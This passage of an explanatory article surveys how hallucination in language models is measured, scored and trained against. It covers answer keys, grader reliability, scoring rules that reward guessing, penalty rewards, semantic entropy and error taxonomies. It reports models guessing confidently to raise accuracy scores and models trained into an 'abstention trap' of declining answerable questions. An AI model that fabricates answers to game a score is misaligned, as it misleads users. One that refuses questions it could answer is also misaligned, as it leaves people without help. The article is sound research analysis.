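All of this makes the answer key more trustworthy but the test less like ordinary use. People ask chatbots about the law without naming a country, and about matters on which good sources disagree. A model that states one side of such a dispute as settled fact has made a serious mistake, and a benchmark without disputed questions can't detect it.

Facts can also change, so a question about Qatar's value-added tax rate has a stable answer only if it names a year, as the version in HalluScore does. Questions about new facts are, in a sense, unfair to a model that finished training before those facts were published. Jackson and colleagues consider that disadvantage reasonable because they want to reward up-to-date knowledge, and they add that fewer than 2% of their questions first became answerable in 2025. They clearly put the user's need for current knowledge ahead of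 fairness to the model, but the unfairness is limited because the prompt lets a model decline to answer.

The choice of questions can distort a score more than any mistake in the answer key. Alansari and Luqman collected 1,500 questions, 1,153 of which passed their quality checks. They tested 17 models on these and kept only the 327 questions on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 new questions of the kinds that had led to hallucinations, without testing them on models first. Lin and colleagues had built TruthfulQA similarly, discarding most of the early questions that GPT-3 answered correctly.

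Filtering like this is sensible for finding weaknesses, but the resulting percentages don't describe everyday error rates. A model that hallucinated on half of the 327 difficult questions and on none of the 826 discarded ones would have a hallucination rate of 50% on the filtered set and about 14% on the original one. Even 14% might not be typical, since the original question writers were asked to aim for false beliefs, obscure facts and questions with no answer.

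### People and programs as graders

Even with an answer key, a person or program must decide whether each reply matches it. Human graders are the usual reference, but they sometimes disagree. In the FActScore project, pairs of annotators who checked the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of claims, depending on which model wrote the text. Those were simple claims about people with Wikipedia pages, so agreement is likely to be lower on harder material.

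Jerry Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with about 16,000 of the human verdicts from that project and found that the two agreed 72% of the time. They then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and sided with SAFE in 76. This is decent evidence that the software can match hired annotators, but it is weaker than it looks because the annotators judged claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. If a true claim is missing from Wikipedia but appears elsewhere, the annotator's rejection and SAFE's acceptance may both be correct given the sources each used.

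An automated grader can also get the overall score right while misjudging individual claims. Min and colleagues built an automatic version of FActScore whose overall scores came within about 2 percentage points of the human ones. If a checker judging 100 claims accepts 10 false ones and rejects 10 true ones, its overall score is exactly right even though a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. Such errors do little harm when ranking models, but they make the checker unreliable for telling a reader which sentences to distrust.

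Older automatic measures are much worse. Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE, which counts the words a reply shares with a reference answer. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on fact-checking with language models, points out that such measures don't assess whether a text is correct, and that a false text can score highly. For example, "The bridge opened in 1931" shares four of its five words with "The bridge opened in 1932". A correct but chatty reply shares only a small part of its words with a short reference.

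*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) showed that using ROUGE to label hallucinations can badly distort evaluations of hallucination detectors. Researchers had often evaluated detectors this way. Compared with human judgments, ROUGE caught most of the real errors but also flagged many answers that were fine. A language model grader agreed better with people, and using it instead of ROUGE lowered the measured performance of some established detectors by as much as 45.9%. Answer length alone worked about as well as some of the sophisticated detection methods. Part of the reported progress had probably come from detectors learning to predict ROUGE's quirks.

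Rahman and colleagues warn that accuracy, the share of verdicts a checker gets right, is misleading when one kind of case dominates. For example, if 95% of a model's claims are true, a checker that approves every claim is 95% accurate but never finds an error.

Jackson and colleagues compared several language models' grading with manual grading and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched the manual grades most closely. The new version of their test uses GPT-5.6 Luna instead. When Artificial Analysis (2026) updated a group of its tests in August, including AA-Omniscience, scores rose slightly because the grading had become more reliable. The models' knowledge hadn't changed, so small differences between scores from different months are weak evidence of a difference in knowledge.

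Graders also need a rule for replies that mix true and made-up claims. Alansari and Luqman had people label replies from all 17 models as hallucinated or not. Among the replies labelled not hallucinated, they separately marked partial hallucinations, which answer the main question but add fabricated facts. If a model correctly answers that the bridge opened in 1932 but makes up the name of its engineer, HalluScore counts the reply as a partial hallucination. The same reply could get full marks on AA-Omniscience, which counts a reply as correct if it fully contains the reference answer.

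The border between hallucination and other kinds of error is less clear. HalluScore includes 37 calculation questions. In one, Mohammed has paid 450 riyals in zakat, the Islamic alms tax, and the model must work out how much money he had. At the usual rate of 2.5%, the answer is 18,000 riyals. A model that replies 16,000 has probably made an arithmetic mistake, and it isn't obvious that this is the same kind of error as inventing a historical event. Alansari and Luqman define hallucination as fluent, convincing output that is inaccurate, misleading or made up, which seems to include a wrong calculation stated confidently.

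Their benchmark also includes a short explanation of each correct answer to help automated graders. Gemini 2.5 Flash was instructed to "Assume the answer is correct" when writing these explanations, and people then reviewed them. Without that review, any wrong answer in the key would have come with a fluent justification, which might make a grader less likely to notice the mistake.

### Why a score doesn't identify a cause

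A benchmark score estimates how often a model's replies match a given answer key, for a specific set of questions and a specific prompt. This is useful for choosing a model. For example, if a library's reference questions resemble those in AA-Omniscience, a librarian could reasonably conclude from the benchmark's figures that Gemini 4 Carbon would leave more of them unanswered than Claude Fable 5.1 and make far fewer false statements.

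Checking answers against a key gives a developer little information about why the model got one wrong. If the key dates a bridge to 1932, a grader marks 1931 incorrect whether the model copied a misprint, mixed up two bridges, guessed, or had the right date stored but failed to produce it.

The names benchmark makers give their measures can hide this. In its announcement about GPT-5.5, Artificial Analysis attributed most of the model's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 to knowledge. The test recorded more correct answers. The score would look the same whether OpenAI had trained the new model on more text or made it better at storing or retrieving what it read.

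Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.5 at different levels of reasoning effort, and its accuracy was 57% at the highest setting and 56% at the next one down. The underlying model was the same, so the extra reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and thinking longer probably wouldn't have fixed most of the remaining wrong answers. The comparison doesn't show whether the correct answers were missing from the training text or the model failed to learn them, which researchers could determine only by examining that text.

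## Experiments with scoring rules that reward or punish guessing

The way people score a benchmark may be part of why a model gives wrong answers, though the score itself can't identify the cause. For example, suppose a student knows 60 of the answers on an exam with 100 multiple-choice questions and four options for each. If wrong answers and blanks both earn nothing, she scores 60 by leaving the rest blank and about 70 by guessing. If she loses a third of a mark for each wrong answer, she gains about 10 marks from her 40 guesses and loses about 10, so she may as well leave those questions blank. She knows the same things under both rules, but the rule affects whether she leaves 40 blanks or makes about 30 mistakes.

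Language models respond to such rules too. The research organisation Epoch AI runs Google's shortened version of SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, Epoch AI used to give models only the question, and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026 Epoch AI added a sentence to the prompt calling the test a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. The average share of questions that the retested models declined fell from 15% to under 1%. This makes it easier to compare what the models can recall, but a wrong answer on the new version is poor evidence of hallucination because the prompt asked for a guess.

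### Why a guess never scores below a blank

Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks favour models that guess, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

Since $p$ can't be negative, guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining, which always scores 0. If at least one of $n$ plausible answers is correct, their probabilities add up to at least 1, so the best guess has at least a $1/n$ chance of being right and abstaining is strictly worse. A model that knows nothing about somebody's birthday can answer "10 September" and have about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

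The argument holds whether or not a model wants points. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that signals when it is unsure and never hallucinates, and a Model B that is the same except that it guesses when unsure. Model B has the higher accuracy, so a developer who selects for accuracy will choose it. A developer who uses accuracy as a training reward will push a single model toward guessing too. In both cases, a human standard of accuracy is part of the process that produced the model, so explaining a false answer by that process partly means explaining it by how people scored answers.

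### What a wrong answer should cost

The obvious remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. Answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero:

$$p - L(1-p) > 0 \quad\iff\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L} = t$$

The threshold $t$ is how likely an answer must be to be correct before it is worth giving. With no penalty it is zero, which is the ordinary case. In the student's exam, $L$ is one third and $t$ is one quarter, exactly her chance of picking the right option blindly. The three penalties that Kalai and colleagues tested have quite different effects on an answer that is 80% likely to be correct:

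| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 |

A model should therefore give this answer under the first two rules and withhold it under the third. AA-Omniscience uses the first rule for its headline score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

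An examiner can produce the same incentives by giving one point for a correct answer, $t$ points for an abstention, and nothing for a wrong answer. With $t = 0.75$, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct, because abstaining guarantees 0.75 points.

Error penalties are old, and Kalai and colleagues cite work on them from 1970. They add the idea of stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the model is given only the question, so it can't adjust to the penalty, and it does badly whenever its tendency to guess or abstain doesn't suit the grader. Under an open rubric, one model can do well whether the grader rewards or punishes guesses, by guessing only when the stated penalty makes it worthwhile.

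### Four models and a consistency check

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea in February 2026 on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The exact GPT version is uncertain because a copy of the instructions for their code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 instead. All four companies have since released newer models.

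The experiments compared each model with a version that had a simple safeguard against hallucination. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. If so, the system returned the first answer; otherwise, it replied "I don't know". The figures below are average scores per question, with the plain model before the arrow and the safeguarded one after it.

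| Model | Closed rubric, $L=0$ | Closed rubric, $L=1$ | Open rubric, $L=0$ | Open rubric, $L=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

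The closed rubric with no penalty measures ordinary accuracy, which the safeguard lowered for every model. Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%. But the safeguard also lowered error rates. The score at $L=1$ is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the error rate. Gemini's fell from about 28% to 9%, GPT-5's from 44% to 14%, Grok's from 47% to 15% and Claude's from 30% to 20%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, even though it removed a third or more of each model's wrong answers.

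The safeguard loses correct answers because it tests only whether a model's repeated answers agree. Suppose a model gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, then gives 1947 on the second attempt. The system abstains, even though 1932 is correct. If the model has instead learned the misprint 1931 well, it gives that year both times and the false date passes the check.

With an open rubric, the safeguarded version beat the plain one at every penalty, but its gains at $L=0$ were only one or two points and came from better answer selection, not from admitting ignorance. The prompt at $L=0$ told the models never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers. At $L=1$ the safeguarded version also won under the closed rubric, so the penalty was enough to reverse the result even when the question didn't state it.

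Stating the penalty did help the plain models. GPT-5's score at $L=1$ rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, because it stopped declining questions it could sometimes get right.

At $L=3$ and $L=9$, all four plain models scored below zero under the open rubric, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question. A negative score at $L=3$ means that less than 75% of the answers the model chose to give were correct, which is below the threshold set in the prompt. The scores alone don't show whether a model overrated its chances of being right or didn't follow the instruction. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more at these penalties, because marking a correct answer wrong lowers the total by 10 points at $L=9$, compared with one point under ordinary accuracy. If 3% of SimpleQA's questions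 are faulty, as its makers estimated, this could lower a model's average score by up to 0.3 at $L=9$ and 0.12 at $L=3$.

### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common the guessing incentive is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combine existing tests. The other two have their own leaderboards: SWE-bench, with 2,294 software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, with 2,500 difficult academic questions. Nine of the ten gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. On SWE-bench, for instance, a model that reports it can't fix a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix.

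WildBench, the one benchmark that gives some credit for abstaining, uses a language model to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. A reply that doesn't help solve the problem, which would probably include "I don't know", gets a 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations can get a 5 or 6. WildBench may therefore score a made-up answer higher than an abstention.

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that gave only false answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated. Some users would ignore the confidence scores and believe the answers.

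Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the survey predates AA-Omniscience. Some older tests reward abstention when it is the right answer. In one question from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a Christian and a Muslim both flee the scene of a bombing, and the reader has to say who planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The guessing proof doesn't apply to such questions, because it assumes that abstaining always scores zero.

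A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows how much accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, first with the bare question and then with an instruction to guess:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question: correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Bare question: wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Bare question: no answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess: correct | 21.8% | 20.2% |
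| Told to guess: wrong | 76.7% | 79.3% |
| Told to guess: no answer | 1.5% | 0.4% |

By accuracy on the bare question, the older o4-mini is the better model, even though it gave nearly four times as many false answers. It takes very little to reverse the ranking. GPT-5-mini comes out ahead if

$$0.160 - 0.208L > 0.206 - 0.768L$$

which holds for any penalty above about 0.08, or a twelfth of a point. Kalai and colleagues had published somewhat different figures for the two models in September 2025, with accuracies of 22% and 24% and error rates of 26% and 75%, but the pattern was the same.

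Telling GPT-5-mini to guess also gives a rough idea of how well it chose when to abstain. With that instruction, it answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about 6 more right. If its other answers stayed much the same, the guesses were right about 9% of the time, compared with 43% for the answers it gave without being told to guess. So most of its abstentions had been sensible, and scoring by accuracy alone had penalized it for them.

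### Objections to changing the scores

In their experiment with four models, Kalai and colleagues tested prompts and scores but didn't retrain any model. They also didn't show that a company would train its models differently if the leaderboards changed. Accuracy scores may well encourage guessing, but some companies' releases suggest that they don't compel it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA, and Anthropic released a model that declined most of Epoch AI's questions.

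Real users also rarely state a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this makes closed rubrics more realistic. A model could learn to guess less when a prompt mentions points and still invent a birthday in ordinary conversation. An open-rubric test wouldn't detect this.

There is also no single right penalty. As Kalai and colleagues say, making up the meaning of an acronym does less harm than making up the weight limit of a lift. Even for the same lift, a figure that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, but a fixed $L$ penalizes both equally. This is a good reason to be wary of any one ranking, but a weaker reason to keep the penalty at zero. Based on the rounded figures for the four models, the consistency check gives a better average score once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds roughly half a point, and few people who rely on factual answers would set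 it lower than that.

Abstaining also leaves users without the facts they needed. GPT-5-mini did this on 63% of questions, which is much better than giving false answers. Better scoring rules can make a model more honest about gaps in its knowledge, but filling those gaps takes better data, better learning or a search tool.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Several research groups have now used such penalties in training, which partly answers the first objection. They use reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend on an answer key. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the common reward as positive for a correct answer, neutral for an abstention and negative for an error. With values of 1, 0 and $-\lambda$, this reward is the same as the exam penalty and has the same threshold.

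*KARL* (2026) provides the most direct support for the guessing argument, in a pilot study comparing kinds of reward. When only correct answers were rewarded, the model became more accurate but entirely stopped abstaining and hallucinated at a high rate. The study shows that the scoring rule produced this behaviour in training, which the SimpleQA experiment could not show.

Rewarding abstention reduces false answers. *TIAR* (2026) reports that Wei and colleagues (2025) reduced hallucination rates by 19.1% by using three reward levels instead of two. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced incorrect responses without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The reward's size controlled the trade-off between accuracy and errors, much as the threshold formula predicts.

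But a model can also learn to abstain too much. Many of these projects use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, in which the model writes a group of responses to each question. Training then favours a response according to its advantage, which is how far its reward $r_i$ lies above the group's average, measured in standard deviations:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

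Suppose a model attempts a hard question eight times, giving six wrong answers and abstaining twice. If a wrong answer earns $-1$ and an abstention 0, each abstention has an advantage of about 1.7. The advantage is the same if a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention only 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference in reward. A tiny reward for abstaining therefore encourages abstaining as strongly as a large one whenever the group contains no correct answer.

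*KARL* calls the result an "abstention trap". Early in training, groups of this kind dominate what the model learns about abstaining, so it starts to abstain before it has found answers it could have reached. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal, no response has an advantage and learning stops. To prevent this, *KARL* trains in two stages, first letting the model explore what it can answer and only then teaching it when to abstain. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) examines a similar collapse and how to repair it.

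*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) varies the reward for declining with the difficulty of the question. It trains search agents, which are models that look for information before they answer. If the agent's estimated chance of success on a question is $p^*$, declining earns a base reward of $1 - p^*$. When that chance is 80%, answering earns 0.8 on average and declining earns 0.2. When it is 30%, answering earns 0.3 and declining earns 0.7. A further adjustment, based on how often the agent should decline across a whole batch of questions, is meant to stop it from refusing everything. But the base reward always puts the break-even point at 50%, the same as a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. That threshold would be far too low for an agent looking up drug doses.

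A fixed penalty trains a model for only one level of risk. An earlier project, Reinforced Hesitation, dealt with this by training a separate model for each penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* instead trains for explicit confidence targets, which allows fine control over how sure the model must be before it answers. Across several benchmarks and model sizes, the method largely preserved general abilities and gave competitive calibration. This is close to training with the open rubric, although somebody still has to choose the target.

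These rewards are also only as accurate as the answer key. If the key gives 1931 for the bridge that opened in 1932, training will reward the misprint and penalize the true date, and a higher penalty for errors will reinforce the mistake more strongly.

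## Measures based on the model's training data and its own knowledge

Benchmarks and training rewards rely on a human record of the facts, and an error in that record makes right answers look wrong. An alternative is to compare an answer with the texts the model was trained on, or with its other answers to the same question. Developers could learn more about the causes of hallucinations from these comparisons than from an accuracy score. The comparisons also test the complaint that human standards don't suit language models, because a standard that suited them should work without a human answer key.

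### Separating hallucination from factuality

In the HalluLens benchmark, Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or the user's input. They call the truth of an answer "factuality" and treat it separately. Hallucination can be checked using only material the model already had, while checking factuality requires an outside reference, and people may disagree about which reference is right.

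Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. In December 2024, somebody asks it about the latest Summer Olympics, and it describes the Tokyo Games of 2021. The answer is false because Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but it agrees with the training data, so they don't call it a hallucination. A true answer can also be a hallucination. If a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games were held on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination.

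The distinction is useful because the two faults need different fixes. Abstaining prevents hallucinations, while extra documents can supply missing facts. But the Tokyo answer can be criticized even on the evidence the model had. Texts from before September 2023 already discussed the plans for Paris, so the answer could have included a warning that it might be out of date.

Bang and colleagues also don't count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even if other parts contradict it. For this reason they classify TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, as a test of factuality rather than hallucination. But a large collection of web pages supports many false claims, such as that the Earth is flat, and if the rule is applied strictly, a model that asserts any of them isn't hallucinating.

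### Three tests built on Wikipedia

Applying this definition properly would require searching the training data, which most companies keep private. Bang and colleagues instead assume that advanced models were trained on Wikipedia and build two of their three tasks from it.

For PreciseWikiQA, a language model writes 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951, from Wikipedia pages that range from obscure to prominent. It writes a new set for each evaluation so that models can't memorize the test. Because the answers are supposed to be in the training data, declining to answer counts as a "false refusal". The hallucination rate is the share of attempted answers that are wrong or unverifiable, whereas AA-Omniscience divides wrong answers by all the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

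LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for replies of at least a paragraph. Software splits each reply into claims and compares them with passages from Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues leave out web search because the web may contain facts newer than the training data.

The questions in NonExistentRefusal are about things that don't exist. Some names recombine parts of real species or medicine names, as in "Penapis lusitanica", and others belong to invented businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. Bang and colleagues checked that the names were unused, then recorded how often a model treated the thing as real.

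They tested 13 models from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are now history. These four show the range:

| Model | Declined short questions | Wrong, share of attempts | Correct, share of all | Accepted invented species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 66% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 11% | 2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% | 60% | 13% |
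| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 95% | 78% |

GPT-4o had the most knowledge and did best on LongWiki, where Wikipedia supported 71% of its claims, but it was much worse than Llama 3.1 405B at recognizing invented names. Declining often doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Llama and Claude 3 Sonnet declined the same share of short questions, but Claude's answers were wrong about twice as often, so its refusals were less well targeted. One Claude model described an invented plant as a flowering species native to Mexico, then added that it could confidently provide little else.

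These results are informative about the models, but they don't really test the data standard. PreciseWikiQA compares a reply with an answer taken from Wikipedia, as a factuality benchmark would. Suppose Wikipedia dates a bridge to 1932 and every other training text dates it to 1931. An answer of 1931 has support in the training data, so it isn't a hallucination by Bang and colleagues' definition, but their test would count it as one. Similarly, LongWiki marks a claim as unsupported if the model learned it from a textbook and Wikipedia doesn't mention it.

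An invented bookstore is absent from both the world and the training data, so the two standards give the same result for questions about invented names. The test can detect when a model makes things up, but it can't show which standard is better. That would take questions on which the standards give different results, like the one about the Olympics.

### Tracing errors back to the training text

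In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) worked in the opposite direction, first identifying false statements by checking them against outside sources, then searching training text for an explanation. Their benchmark has 10,923 prompts in nine tasks, including writing code, finding scientific references and summarizing articles. Software breaks each reply into checkable units and compares them with a source chosen for the task. For example, it looks up packages in the Python Package Index and paper titles in Semantic Scholar.

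They collected about 150,000 replies from 14 models, the best of which was GPT-4. Its share of false units ranged from 4% for package names to 86% for a set of yes-or-no questions that also asked for a justification, such as whether 7411 is a prime number. Those models are long out of date, but the method for classifying their errors is still useful. It has three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
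- **Type B:** the training data contained the incorrect fact, or contained something that became incorrect out of context.
- **Type C:** the training data contained neither.

For the bridge that opened in 1932, an answer of 1947 is a Type A error if the texts give 1932 and a Type C error if they give no date. An answer of 1931 that repeats a misprint in the texts is a Type B error, a category missing from Bowen Xu's division between false memorization and false generalization. An error can also be both A and B. A collection of web pages may contain both news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy theories that he was born in Kenya, so a model trained on it that answers "Kenya" makes both errors.

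The types varied with the task. When models gave US senators the wrong college, the correct one was often in the training text, which suggests Type A. Ravichander and colleagues also asked models for accounts of famous meetings between people whose lives didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. They examined 100 cases from each of three models that often invented such meetings and found that the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so the models probably hadn't copied the meetings from anywhere.

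By contrast, Ravichander and colleagues found between 38% and 72% of the invented software package names, depending on the model, in the text they searched. Some came from a file in somebody's own project, some from packages that developers had since abandoned, and some from programs in other languages. In these cases the model had reproduced a real name in a setting where it didn't work.

A few of these "invented" names may not have been errors. The list includes `rest_framework`, the name programmers use to import a popular library. The package index lists that library as `djangorestframework`, so a check against the index rejects working code. The type of an error is only meaningful if the answer was an error, and the check for that relied on an outside reference that was sometimes wrong.

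Finding a name in the training text also doesn't prove that the model got it from there. Another name on the list, `my_class`, is a common placeholder in programming examples and would appear in almost any large collection of code. A useful comparison would be how often the same text contains equally plausible names that the models didn't produce. The sample is also small, since the 72% is 21 of 29 names.

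The bigger problem is which text to search. Of these models, only OLMo had publicly disclosed training data, which contained 28 of its 73 invented names, the lowest share for any of them. As substitutes, Ravichander and colleagues searched C4, a public collection, for the Llama models and OpenWebText for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A substitute may lack much of a model's training data and include text that wasn't in it. Even a search of all the training data can miss a fact that the text only implies. For example, a search for "1932" wouldn't find a page saying that the bridge opened in the same year as Sydney Harbour Bridge.

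Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave causes to later research. Like Rathkopf, they first check an answer against the facts to determine whether it is wrong, then use the learning process to classify the error, and this order still seems right.

### Measuring how much the answers vary

People outside a company can't search its training data, but they can ask its model the same question many times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to look for confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the random numbers the software uses to pick tokens. For example, if someone repeats the same question about the target of the drug sotorasib, a model might sometimes name the right variant of a protein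 and sometimes a different one.

Their method has three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the question several times, ten in most of their experiments.
2. **Group.** A second language model compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to the same question.
3. **Compute the entropy.** Entropy is a number that increases as the answers spread more evenly over more groups.

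If $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The standard version calculates $p_c$ by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in each group. Some companies don't release those probabilities, so a simpler version sets $p_c$ to the share of answers that fall in the group.

Suppose a model answers ten times that a bridge opened in some year, giving 1932 five times, 1947 three times and 1931 twice. By the simpler version,

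$$SE = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03$$

Ten answers with the same year would score 0, and ten answers with different years would score $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A developer can set a threshold above which the system warns the user or declines to answer. The grouping makes the score useful because, without it, ten differently worded answers that all gave 1932 would also score 2.30.

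The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. One model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six models. They scored it by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would look more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. They also adapted the method to biographies written by GPT-4. Software split each biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and measured how much the model's new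 answers varied.

This was an advance in 2024, although the models were small or old even then. Agnimo and colleagues ran a wider test, also on older models, and often found only a weak link between uncertainty and hallucination.

Other detectors rely on similar assumptions. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* counts how often each word appears in a set of sampled answers and treats a reply as suspicious if its words are rare among them. If the correct date is 1932 but nine of ten samples give 1931, this part of the detector will tend to flag a reply that gives 1932.

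### Errors that come out the same every time

A model that has learned the misprint thoroughly will answer 1931 all ten times. Its semantic entropy is zero, the best possible score, even though every answer is false. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. They still think confabulations are a major kind of error, because semantic entropy predicted mistakes better than rival methods that could also detect other kinds of error.

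Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, which withheld an answer when two attempts disagreed, gives a rough estimate of how common repeated errors are in newer models. When the prompt contained only the question, roughly a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, as did two thirds of Claude Opus 4.5's. Claude had already declined to answer about a third of the questions, which probably removed many of the answers that would have varied between attempts.

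The true share of stable errors is probably lower, because two attempts can agree by luck and some of the "errors" that remain may be mistakes in the answer key. More samples would catch some of the remaining errors. Checking consistency seems to remove a large part of the problem in newer models but leave a substantial part.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Repeating a question in the same words shows only whether the answer is stable under that one prompt. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) changed the prompt to separate cases where the model has no correct answer to give from cases where it can answer correctly but gives a wrong answer when the wording changes.

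They first tested what three models knew. Each model answered each trivia question six times, once by always taking the most probable token and five times with some randomness. They counted a question as known if all six replies contained the correct answer, and attributed the error to ignorance if none did. They excluded questions with one to five correct replies.

They then placed new text before the known questions and counted how often the models answered incorrectly. The ranges below cover the three models on two sets of questions.

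| Text before the question | Wrong on known questions, TriviaQA | Wrong on known questions, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| A request for factual and precise answers | 4–5% | 8–12% |
| A request in the voice of an invented character | 4–6% | 9–13% |
| A story about two students who only need to pass a test | 4–6% | 9–14% |
| Three other questions with wrong answers | 11–18% | 16–24% |

A model's mistakes are unsurprising after it has seen three wrong answers. The first row is more worrying because the request gives the model no reason to make a mistake. One model correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then changed its answer to the Arctic fox when asked to be factual.

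The two kinds of error also responded differently when Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be precise regardless of any problems in the text. Depending on the model and the prompt, the instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the model could answer from its own knowledge, but only about 3% or less of the errors from ignorance. Such an instruction can sometimes bring out an answer the model has stored, but can't supply missing knowledge. They also found some sign of the difference between the two kinds of error in the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text.

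Different models got different questions wrong. Of the known questions that at least one model in a pair answered wrongly, only 10% to 36% were answered wrongly by both. This supports part of the case against human standards, since people can't assume that a question that looks easy to them, or that one model handles well, will be easy for another model.

But this version of the knowledge standard still depends on the facts, because a question counts as known only if the model's replies match the answer key. A model that answers 1931 all six times, when the key gives 1932, goes into the same group as a model that gives six random years. The usual advice for ignorance is to search for the answer or abstain, but a model that consistently answers 1931 shows no uncertainty that would trigger either. The definition left open whether a stored falsehood counts as knowledge, and here the researchers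 decided that it doesn't.

### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model's hesitation might still help identify the cases in which it can answer correctly but doesn't. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues tested this in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) with seven versions of the Mistral, Llama and Gemma models. They kept only questions that a model had reliably answered correctly, then asked them again after either the story about the students or a message in a childlike voice asking for help with a school project.

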